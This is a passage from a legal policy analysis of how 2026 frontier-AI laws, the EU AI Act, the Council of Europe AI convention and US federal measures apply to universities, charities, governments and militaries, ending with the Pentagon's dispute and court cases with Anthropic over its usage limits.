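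The company is a "corporation" in New York and Illinois and a "person" in the ordinary legal sense in California. The charity is also a person, but it avoids the heavier duties because they depend on the previous year's revenue, not on spending. A start-up that relies on investors' money would avoid them for the same reason. It is less clear whether a charity that raised $600 million in a single year would avoid them, because none of the acts specifies whether donations count as gross revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger is based on spending, so it would treat the charity like a company if the charity spent slightly more.

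New York exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. The legislature exempted Empire AI, a consortium through which New York universities share a computing centre, in a separate clause. Empire AI is not itself a college, and the separate clause suggests that the legislature did not expect the university exemption to cover joint bodies automatically. On a literal reading, a Massachusetts university whose model operates in New York gets no exemption, and a New York university loses its exemption for a model that it sells as a commercial service.

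Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that SB 53 has no equivalent exemption. A private university in California that trained a frontier model by itself could become a large frontier developer, because the revenue test counts tuition and hospital income as well as AI revenue. In Illinois, a private university such as Northwestern would have every duty, while the University of Illinois could argue that it has none because it is a governmental body.

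SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be set up if the state funds it, preferably within the University of California. The law doesn't exempt the cluster or the people who train models on it, although New York exempted its own equivalent by name.

The national laboratory is the hardest of the four for a state to regulate. A limited liability company owned by the University of Chicago runs Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and Illinois's definition of "person" includes limited liability companies. But however a state defines "person", it cannot directly regulate a federally owned facility doing federal work, even if a private contractor runs it, unless Congress clearly allows this. The US Supreme Court restated that rule in *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988).

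### Federal arrangements in 2026

Congress could bind the laboratories, but in 2026 the federal government dealt with frontier models mostly through executive action and voluntary agreements. President Trump issued an executive order on June 2 directing officials to secretly test new models' hacking abilities and decide which should count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to trusted partners. A draft from May would have allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises companies to allow for this period in their release plans. The arrangement is voluntary, however, and the order expressly disclaims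 any mandatory licence, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes.

A test of what a model can do could in principle apply to any owner, but the government has told only selected companies how its test works, so a university outside that group cannot check whether its model would count. Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the details would go only to companies that might take part. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms reviewed a draft in August. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, described the discontent among smaller developers, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to publish the document.

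Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a mandatory power. On June 12, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

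The June action bound one named company, but the Commerce Department's export regulations apply to more kinds of people and organisations than any other American rule in this section. They define "person" to include governments, government agencies and organisations "whether or not organized for profit". A charity or a university that sent a controlled technology abroad would need a licence, just as Anthropic would. An exception exempts many of the US government's own exports from the licence requirement.

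The accord of September 29 returned to voluntary commitments, which companies made to the president. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The accord does not bind developers that did not sign, and it creates no licence that a signatory could lose.

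The proposed self-regulatory body's rules would be binding. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later helped develop a similar plan, which was under White House review in July.

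Thomas's design would require "any entity" with a model trained on 10^26 or more operations to join, so a charity would have to. Thomas doesn't say whether a government laboratory counts as an entity. Foreign companies would have to follow the rules but would have no vote. Businesses that deploy open-weight models could use only those on a register of cleared models, and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. This would extend the rules beyond developers, which no state frontier law does. However, Thomas expects them to work better for businesses than for individuals.

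The Cato Institute objects to giving a single private body so much power. The Constitution requires public officials to supervise a private regulator that can punish unwilling members, and close supervision would remove much of the speed that makes self-regulation attractive. The institute would prefer several specialised testing bodies, each answering to an agency that already has expertise in its subject, and only the government would decide whether to block a model.

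Self-regulation is also harder to enforce against non-commercial members. Stockbrokers obey FINRA largely because expulsion would put them out of business. A national laboratory that sells nothing has no business to lose, so a self-regulatory body for AI would need some other power over it. Congress would probably be reluctant to let a private organisation discipline a federal facility.

### The Federal Trade Commission and non-profits

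Voluntary promises can still have legal consequences for companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices, which might include a company publicly promising an outside audit and never arranging one. The FTC's power over non-profits is much narrower, because the Federal Trade Commission Act applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations" and defines a corporation as a body that carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members".

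When deciding whether the FTC has jurisdiction over a non-profit, courts look at what the organisation does with its money as well as its legal form. In *Community Blood Bank v. FTC* (1969), a federal appeals court held that the FTC had no jurisdiction over genuinely non-profit blood banks. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court let the FTC proceed against a non-profit association because it gave substantial economic benefits to dentists who practised for profit. The FTC can also pursue a sham charity that enriches its founders. A charity that spent donations on training a model and gave the model away would probably be out of reach, even if it lied about its safety tests. A state acting as a sovereign would probably be out of reach too, because a federal appeals court held in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990) that such a state is not a "person"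 under the FTC Act.

This gap matters little for OpenAI. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must consider a public purpose but can still pay profits to shareholders. OpenAI Group sells the models, so the FTC can act against it directly. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation. The state laws add together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates, including a parent that controls it, so splitting an organisation into a foundation and a company doesn't avoid those laws either.

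The non-profit gap would matter if a foundation trained and released a model itself, as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle does with its open models. In that case, state attorneys general would be more useful than the FTC, because they supervise charities and can sue directors who misuse charitable assets. But those powers protect the charity's money and purpose, and a charity can release a dangerous model while still following its purpose.

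### Reasons for the exemptions

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. A California Assembly committee analysis describes the bill as very light-touch and much narrower than SB 1047. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal law that would cover only a handful of rich developers, on the grounds that the most pressing risks come from them.

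New York's findings praise the state's universities but give no reason for exempting them. A defender could argue that university researchers check companies' safety claims, and that paperwork would take time from this work. But most university research on AI doesn't involve models large enough for any of the acts to apply, so it doesn't need an exemption. The acts also don't count sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation as deployment, so a laboratory that shared its model only with other testers would not have to publish a report on it. New York's exemption mostly benefits a rich university that trains a frontier model and would otherwise have all the duties of a large developer.

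The argument for covering universities and non-profits is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its owner's tax status. If a charity and a company trained identical models, a thief could use either for the same attack. A university might be easier to steal from, because its networks have to serve thousands of students and visiting researchers. The argument that rules would overburden small organisations is also weak for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A training run of that size cost more than $100 million when California legislators were debating SB 1047, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, and an organisation that can afford it can afford a safety report. Thomas similarly argues that start-ups' membership costs would be tiny compared with their computing bills.

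That will become less true as computing gets cheaper. Analysts expect about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and some will presumably come from organisations with modest budgets. Lighter duties for them would make sense, but a size test can provide those whether or not the owner is a university. ARI's proposal does this by covering developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would cover the hypothetical charity that the state revenue tests miss, provided that the charity spent at least $100 million of its yearly $1 billion on training.

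Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which developers make cheaply by training a small model to imitate a large one. The March amendments removed them. The change doesn't mention universities, but it may have freed more research groups from the law, because laboratories that can't afford a frontier training run can often afford distillation. Maldonado would define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities instead of training compute, and that test would also apply regardless of the owner's legal form.

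Ownership can still be a rough guide to risk. A company that serves hundreds of millions of users can do more damage with a faulty model than a university that keeps one in a laboratory, and the company is also under pressure from competitors. But the difference in damage depends on how widely each releases its model, and a university that published its model's weights would lose control of them completely. A law can base exemptions on conduct instead of ownership. The federal export regulations, for example, exclude information from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, whether they work at a university or a company. That rule suits scientific papers better than dangerous models, because the main worry with such models is that they will be published. An AI law might therefore exempt models that researchers keep secure and do not release.

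For now, the university exemption probably leaves out very few models. A cluster of 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations. The gap for federal laboratories is much larger. In October 2025 the Energy Department and Nvidia announced a machine with 100,000 chips for Argonne National Laboratory, which at the same speed per chip could reach that total in about a month. The department sets Argonne's security rules and can replace its contractor, but it would be supervising its own project, and the state frontier laws could not make it tell the public what the model can do.

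## Two European instruments that bind public authorities: the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, explicitly covers government bodies. Public authorities and agencies, like companies and individuals, are providers if they build an AI system or general-purpose model and supply it under their own name, whether for payment or free. The definition of a deployer covers the same range of actors, and neither definition mentions revenue. A city council that buys software to rank housing applicants is therefore a deployer, just like a bank that buys software to rank borrowers, and a ministry that builds its own system is a provider.

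According to the European Commission, the EU's executive, the act applies to public and private actors inside and outside the EU if they supply AI in the EU or use it there. It also applies to the EU's own institutions. A foreign company has duties even if its system stays outside the EU, as long as it intends the output for use there. Otherwise a European firm could avoid the act by sending its data to a contractor abroad. Foreign police forces and courts are exempt when they work with European authorities under a cooperation agreement, provided their country adequately protects fundamental rights.

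The duties depend mostly on risk. The act bans a few practices outright and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending, education, policing and border control. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, poses a systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test and secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, or lift the presumption for a larger one that is not among the most advanced.

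The act gives universities no exemption like New York's. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and their country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model documented with the act's transparency duties in mind. Non-profits may be able to avoid the duties on general-purpose models, which apply once a provider places a model on the market. That means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if for free. The hypothetical charity that trained a frontier model with an old gift could argue that giving the model away is not commercial. Under the Commission's general guidance on product law, such questions are settled case by case, based on how regularly an organisation supplies its products and what it intends. A charity with millions of regular users would probably lose the argument.

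### The exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes

Article 2 of the act contains its main exemptions. The widest exempts any AI system supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", in the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A separate sentence protects member states' powers over national security, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with the work.

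In the Clearview case, British judges refused to let a private company rely on its government customers' exclusion. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a company that builds a system solely for an intelligence service has no duties, and neither does a consultant who runs the system for the service. If the surveillance platform in Mali had belonged to a European state, the act would not have applied to the consultant who designed it, but Anthropic would still have had a provider's duties for Claude because it sells the model for many other purposes.

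Legislators explained the exclusion in the act's preamble, which guides interpretation but creates no duties. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) first cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. It also says that public international law is a better framework for armed forces' use of lethal force. For security agencies, it cites their operational needs and the national rules that already govern them.

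The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The table shows how it would apply to one system that recognises faces.

| Situation | Who has duties under the act |
|---|---|
| A company builds the system only for an intelligence service | Nobody |
| A company sells the system to both the army and the police | The company and the police, but not the army |
| The army adopts a system sold for civilian use | The company, but not the army |
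| An intelligence service lends its own system to police looking for a missing child | The police, who must make sure that it complies |

A supplier with any civilian or police customers therefore has to meet the act's requirements for the whole product. These requirements probably cover much of the market, since few companies want to build a system they can sell only to intelligence agencies. An army that buys a product covered by the act benefits from the supplier's testing, even though the army has no duties under the act.

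The boundary between national security, which the act excludes, and public security, which it covers, is much less clear. The act defines neither term. Preventing a terrorist attack is police work in some countries, intelligence work in others, and both in most. A government that wanted to watch a protest movement could assign the task to its security service and call the movement a threat to the state. A regulator could challenge that description in court, but only if it knew the AI system existed.

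### Research, personal use and open-source release

Two clauses of the EU AI Act exempt research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development on any AI before it reaches the market or comes into use, except for tests in real-world conditions. Legislators justified the exemptions on the grounds of scientific freedom and promoting innovation.

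Both clauses depend on what the organisation is doing, so a company's laboratory can rely on them just as a university's can. New York's exemption, by contrast, applies to accredited institutions in the state. The EU's clauses stop applying when the research ends, so a university that starts using an experimental system to mark exams has the same duties as any other deployer. The clauses also don't exempt a university that uses an ordinary commercial system in research.

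The act is less clear about whether it covers a developer that keeps its best model for itself. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of the act that would cover such internal use and tests them against the research clauses. The definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", which favours coverage. But under the definitions a provider can put only a system into service, while a bare model has to be placed on the market. The preamble also suggests that a model stays outside the rules for general-purpose models if its developer uses it only for inessential internal processes that don't affect anyone's rights. A company or a government laboratory could argue that this applies to a model it uses to speed up its own research.

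Individuals have no deployer's duties when they use AI in "a purely personal non-professional activity". The act's preamble doesn't explain this exemption, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about personal liberty fits it well. The clause also exempts personal use from the 2026 ban on tools that make sexual deepfakes, so other laws have to cover many individual users.

The clause covers only use, so a person who develops a system and offers it to others can still be a provider. It is also doubtful whether political activism counts as purely personal. The hacktivist who built a search engine for finding a party's adherents had no professional purpose, but the site was open to visitors. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a case on an earlier data protection law, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing information about people on an open website was not a purely personal activity. A court could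 reason the same way about AI, although a hacktivist may well be unable to pay what the court orders.

The last carve-out in Article 2 covers AI systems released under free and open-source licences, whoever releases them. Legislators wanted to encourage the research and innovation that open software makes possible. The exemption does not cover systems supplied for high-risk uses, systems that fall under the act's bans, or chatbots and other systems subject to transparency duties. Developers of open general-purpose models are also exempt from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The developer of a very large open-weight model therefore has to assess its dangers before release.

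### Rules written mainly for the state

The act's best-known restriction on government is its ban on police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This usually means running live camera footage through facial recognition to pick out people in a crowd. The ban also covers anyone working on behalf of the police, so a force can't avoid it by hiring a security company. "Real-time" includes systems with a short delay, because the police could otherwise wait a few seconds and claim to be searching a recording.

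Legislators thought this kind of surveillance could make a large part of the population feel constantly watched and discourage people from joining demonstrations. They also worried about errors, which can affect some ethnic groups more than others, and about how little time there is to check a match before officers act on it. The Commission says even a 0.1% error rate matters when the police scan a large population. If 200,000 people passed through a station in a day, that rate would produce 200 errors.

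A member state can pass a law allowing exceptions to the ban for three purposes. The police may search for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or another threat to people's lives or safety. They may also look for suspects in 16 listed types of serious crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. The ban has no exceptions in a state that passes no such law.

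Each use also needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete all the data and results. The police must also notify their country's data protection authority and AI regulator of each use.

The ban covers only the use of the technology, so a company may still build and sell it. The police may still search older recordings with authorisation. The ban does not apply to private users, so a supermarket that scans customers' faces for known shoplifters does not break it, although data protection law severely restricts the practice. On this one point, the act is stricter on the state than on companies. The difference is defensible because a shop can only ask a person to leave, while a police force can arrest people and keep a record of who attends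 a protest.

Several other rules affect public bodies most. The act forbids using AI to predict, from profiling alone, whether a person will commit a crime. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, public authorities and private companies that provide public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The only other private users with this duty are those that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Most entries are public, but only regulators can see those for policing and migration.

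The ban on social scoring, by contrast, became broader before the act was passed. A social score rates people by their behaviour or character, and the act forbids scores that lead to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. The Commission's 2021 proposal applied this ban only to public authorities and those acting for them. The final act applies it to everybody, since a private landlord's score can keep a person out of a home just as a housing office's can.

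### Fines for companies and for public bodies

The act treats companies and public bodies much more differently on fines. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the maximum fines for companies, but Article 100 of the act sets much lower limits for EU institutions.

| | Banned practice | Most other breaches | Misleading a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €15 million or 3% | €7.5 million or 1% |
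| EU institution | €1.5 million | €750,000 | €750,000 |
| National or local authority | Each member state decides | Each member state decides | Each member state decides |

For most companies the limit is the higher of the two figures. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for a banned practice, more than 460 times the maximum for an EU agency. Suppose obeying the ban would cost either of them €1 million. Leaving reputation aside, the earlier condition for compliance implies that the company should obey if its chance of paying the full fine is above about 0.14%, and the agency only if its chance is above about 67%.

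Even that calculation overstates the pressure on the agency, because fines on EU institutions go into the EU's general budget, which also funds most of those institutions. The agency's position is similar to the earlier example of a public body whose fine returns to its own treasury. The act also requires that a fine not disrupt the institution's work.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees EU institutions under the act and can fine them. Its record in data protection suggests that its orders may matter more than fines. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and it ordered the Commission to fix this but did not fine it. The Commission challenged the decision in court but also changed its contracts and settings. In July 2025, about four years after the investigation began, the EDPS accepted that the Commission now complied.

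Under the AI Act, each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities. The EU's data protection regulation has given states almost the same choice since 2018, and their decisions vary widely. Germany and Austria generally exempt public authorities from fines. Ireland limits fines on public bodies to €1 million, unless the body competes with private companies. Sweden's limit is 10 million kronor, a little under €1 million. The Netherlands lets its regulator fine public authorities up to the same limits as companies.

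The Dutch regulator has used this power to fine the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of data on the nationality of people claiming childcare benefits, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both payments went from one part of the Dutch state to another. The benefits scandal had brought down the government in January 2021, before either fine. A minister who remembers that has a strong reason to check the next algorithm, but this kind of pressure exists only after journalists, members of parliament or victims have discovered the harm, whereas routine fines can punish breaches that never become scandals.

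The European Parliament and Council strengthened enforcement of the AI Act in 2026, mostly against companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The office can enter business premises, demand explanations and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National regulators remain responsible for certain systems provided by police and border authorities. A national regulator must also assist the office if it needs access to a public authority's data in an investigation.

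### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Many of the duties on public bodies do not apply yet. The 2026 regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their regulators in time.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, including the one on live facial recognition by police |
| 2 August 2026 | The act in general, apart from the duties with later dates |
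| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as policing, hiring and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

As of December 2026, a police force therefore cannot use live facial recognition outside the permitted exceptions. But the act does not yet require the force to get authorisation before searching old recordings or to assess how its high-risk systems affect people's rights. Other laws may already require some of this.

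The transition rules are stricter for public authorities than for companies. A high-risk system already in use when the duties start is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a bank could in theory run an old credit-scoring system for decades. A welfare office, however, must bring its old system into line by August 2030 even if nobody changes it. The amendments delayed the start of the duties for policing and welfare by 16 months but kept the 2030 deadline, so public authorities have less time between the two dates.

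### A convention that starts with public authorities

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty, so it binds the countries and international bodies that join it. They must apply its principles through their own laws. The principles include transparency, equality, privacy and accountability, and people whose rights are violated must have a remedy.

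Article 3 of the convention requires each party to apply the whole convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do, and it can change this declaration at any time.

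This is almost the reverse of the American state laws, which concentrate on developers outside government. The convention also treats a contractor that does the state's work as part of the state. If a company like Clearview ran a system for the police of a country that had joined, the convention's rules would apply to it even though it is private.

The convention took two years to negotiate. The 46 Council of Europe member states, the EU and 11 other countries took part, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Early drafts treated public and private actors alike. American negotiators wanted countries to be able to leave companies out, while the European Commission wanted the treaty to match the AI Act, which was then going through the EU's legislature. The two-part clause allowed both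 to sign. Foreign ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

Civil society groups objected to the process as well as the result. They had seats in the negotiating body, but from January 2023 the governments drafted the text in a smaller group that excluded them. Early in 2024, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and many other organisations and academics published an open letter asking the negotiators to provide the same protection whether a public authority or a company used AI, and to remove the broad exemption for national security.

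Their objection about companies is persuasive, because a government could describe almost any policy as an appropriate measure, such as relying on voluntary promises from its AI developers. The convention creates no court or fines to deal with such a case, only a conference where the parties discuss each other's reports. The defence of the compromise is that human rights treaties have always bound states first, and that the United States might not have signed a text with compulsory rules for companies. But a signature creates few duties without ratification, and the United States has not ratified the convention.

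Parties to the convention need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

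### The EU's ratification and the convention's status

The European Parliament approved the convention in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified it on May 15, 2026, at a meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026).

In the declaration attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors through the AI Act. The decision adds that the EU will carry out the convention only through the act and other existing EU laws. This probably changes little for European companies, since they already had to obey those laws. It also leaves the act's gaps in place. A company whose AI is neither high-risk nor subject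 to transparency rules has few duties under the act, so the convention's principles will apply to it mainly through laws on privacy, discrimination and product safety.

Two other signatories have made declarations. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The remaining signatories don't have to make declarations until they ratify.

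The convention had not entered into force by late October 2026. At that point, the Dutch government's Treaty Database record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, the EU's. According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, the earliest date would have been April 1, 2027.

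The EU has made the target harder to reach. It is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The EU also decided that its 27 members should not join separately. Those three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 members of the Council of Europe, 15 of which have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The EU left itself an alternative. If it does not get 27 votes in the conference of the parties, the Commission should propose letting the EU's members join too.

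### The dispute over the national security exclusions

Critics of the security exclusions argue that an intelligence service that can use AI to search every phone record in a country has more power over its citizens than almost any company, and that the people it watches seldom find out. They also object that governments decide for themselves which activities concern national security, so an agency and its private suppliers could avoid the act's testing and record-keeping requirements by labelling their work as national security.

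The legal reply is that the treaty leaves national security to member states, so EU legislators could not have put the AI Act's regulators in charge of national intelligence services. This argument is strong for work the services do themselves but weaker for companies. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied to a British rule requiring telecoms companies to give bulk data to the security agencies. The court said that a national security purpose did not by itself make EU law inapplicable. EU legislators could probably have required a private supplier to test its surveillance software before selling it to a security service, but they chose not to.

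Defenders of the exclusions also point out that human rights law still applies. All 46 members of the Council of Europe must obey the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exception for intelligence services. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because no independent body had authorised it. The judgment shows that a court can restrain an intelligence service. But the first applicants went to court in 2013, after the American contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the programme, and they would have had little evidence without the leak.

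For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require testing, record-keeping and an assigned human overseer before anyone suffers harm. Human rights judges can eventually demand similar safeguards, but they decide one case at a time and usually after the harm has occurred. For armies, a closer substitute for the Act is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined it to review the legality of any new weapon. The Protocol has no counterpart for the software that an intelligence service uses on its own population.

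The convention is unlikely to fill this gap inside the EU. Its security clause assumes that parties' agencies respect human rights, but the member states are not parties, and the EU has no power over their agencies. The Council of the European Union also told the Commission, in the decision approving ratification, not to discuss national security activities in the conference of the parties. A member state's parliament could still require the country's security service to give its watchdog the tests and records that the AI Act will require for high-risk police systems, since neither the act nor the convention would prevent this.

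## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over who limits military AI

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's, which exempts military uses. Its limits on military AI come from older laws, Defense Department policies and the terms on which companies sell their models. In 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, set out to remove the limits in companies' terms. Its dispute with Anthropic reached two federal courts, which came to opposite conclusions.

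### The contract and the two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had more freedom than ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision.

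Only the contract enforced these two limits. Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. The company can watch for misuse by an ordinary customer, such as the consultant in Mali, and close the account, but it had to rely on the Pentagon's word. The chance of Anthropic catching a breach, which is part of the earlier condition for compliance, was therefore close to zero.

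In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei also offered several times to help the department switch suppliers.

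Michael later cited two incidents as reasons to distrust Anthropic. By his account, its negotiators said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

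On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from sensitive government work. Or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential.

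### The measures against the company

Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounts. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

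On March 3, Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The department's chief information officer later ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Civilian agencies cut Anthropic off too, including the Treasury, the State Department and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, many times the value of the contract in dispute. The government could therefore punish Anthropic heavily for insisting on a limit, whereas if Anthropic had discovered the Pentagon breaking that limit, it could at most have sued for breach of contract.

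Anthropic went to court on March 9. It had to bring two cases because Congress assigned challenges under section 4713 to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin, in California, suspended the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the appeals court declined to suspend the section 4713 designation, because it did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the two rulings together meant that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep buying it. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models.

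### Why the two courts disagreed

| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
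| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | Notice and a hearing afterwards were enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The government won 2–1 |

Congress passed the law behind section 3252 because it feared that foreign suppliers would hide malicious code in military systems. Lin held that the section covers covert acts, and that a company arguing openly over contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that the department had skipped its own safeguards. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available, but he did not discuss any.

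The government's explanation changed during the case. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic presented evidence that it could not do this, he wrote only about the risk of hidden changes in a future version. The government also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with the company.

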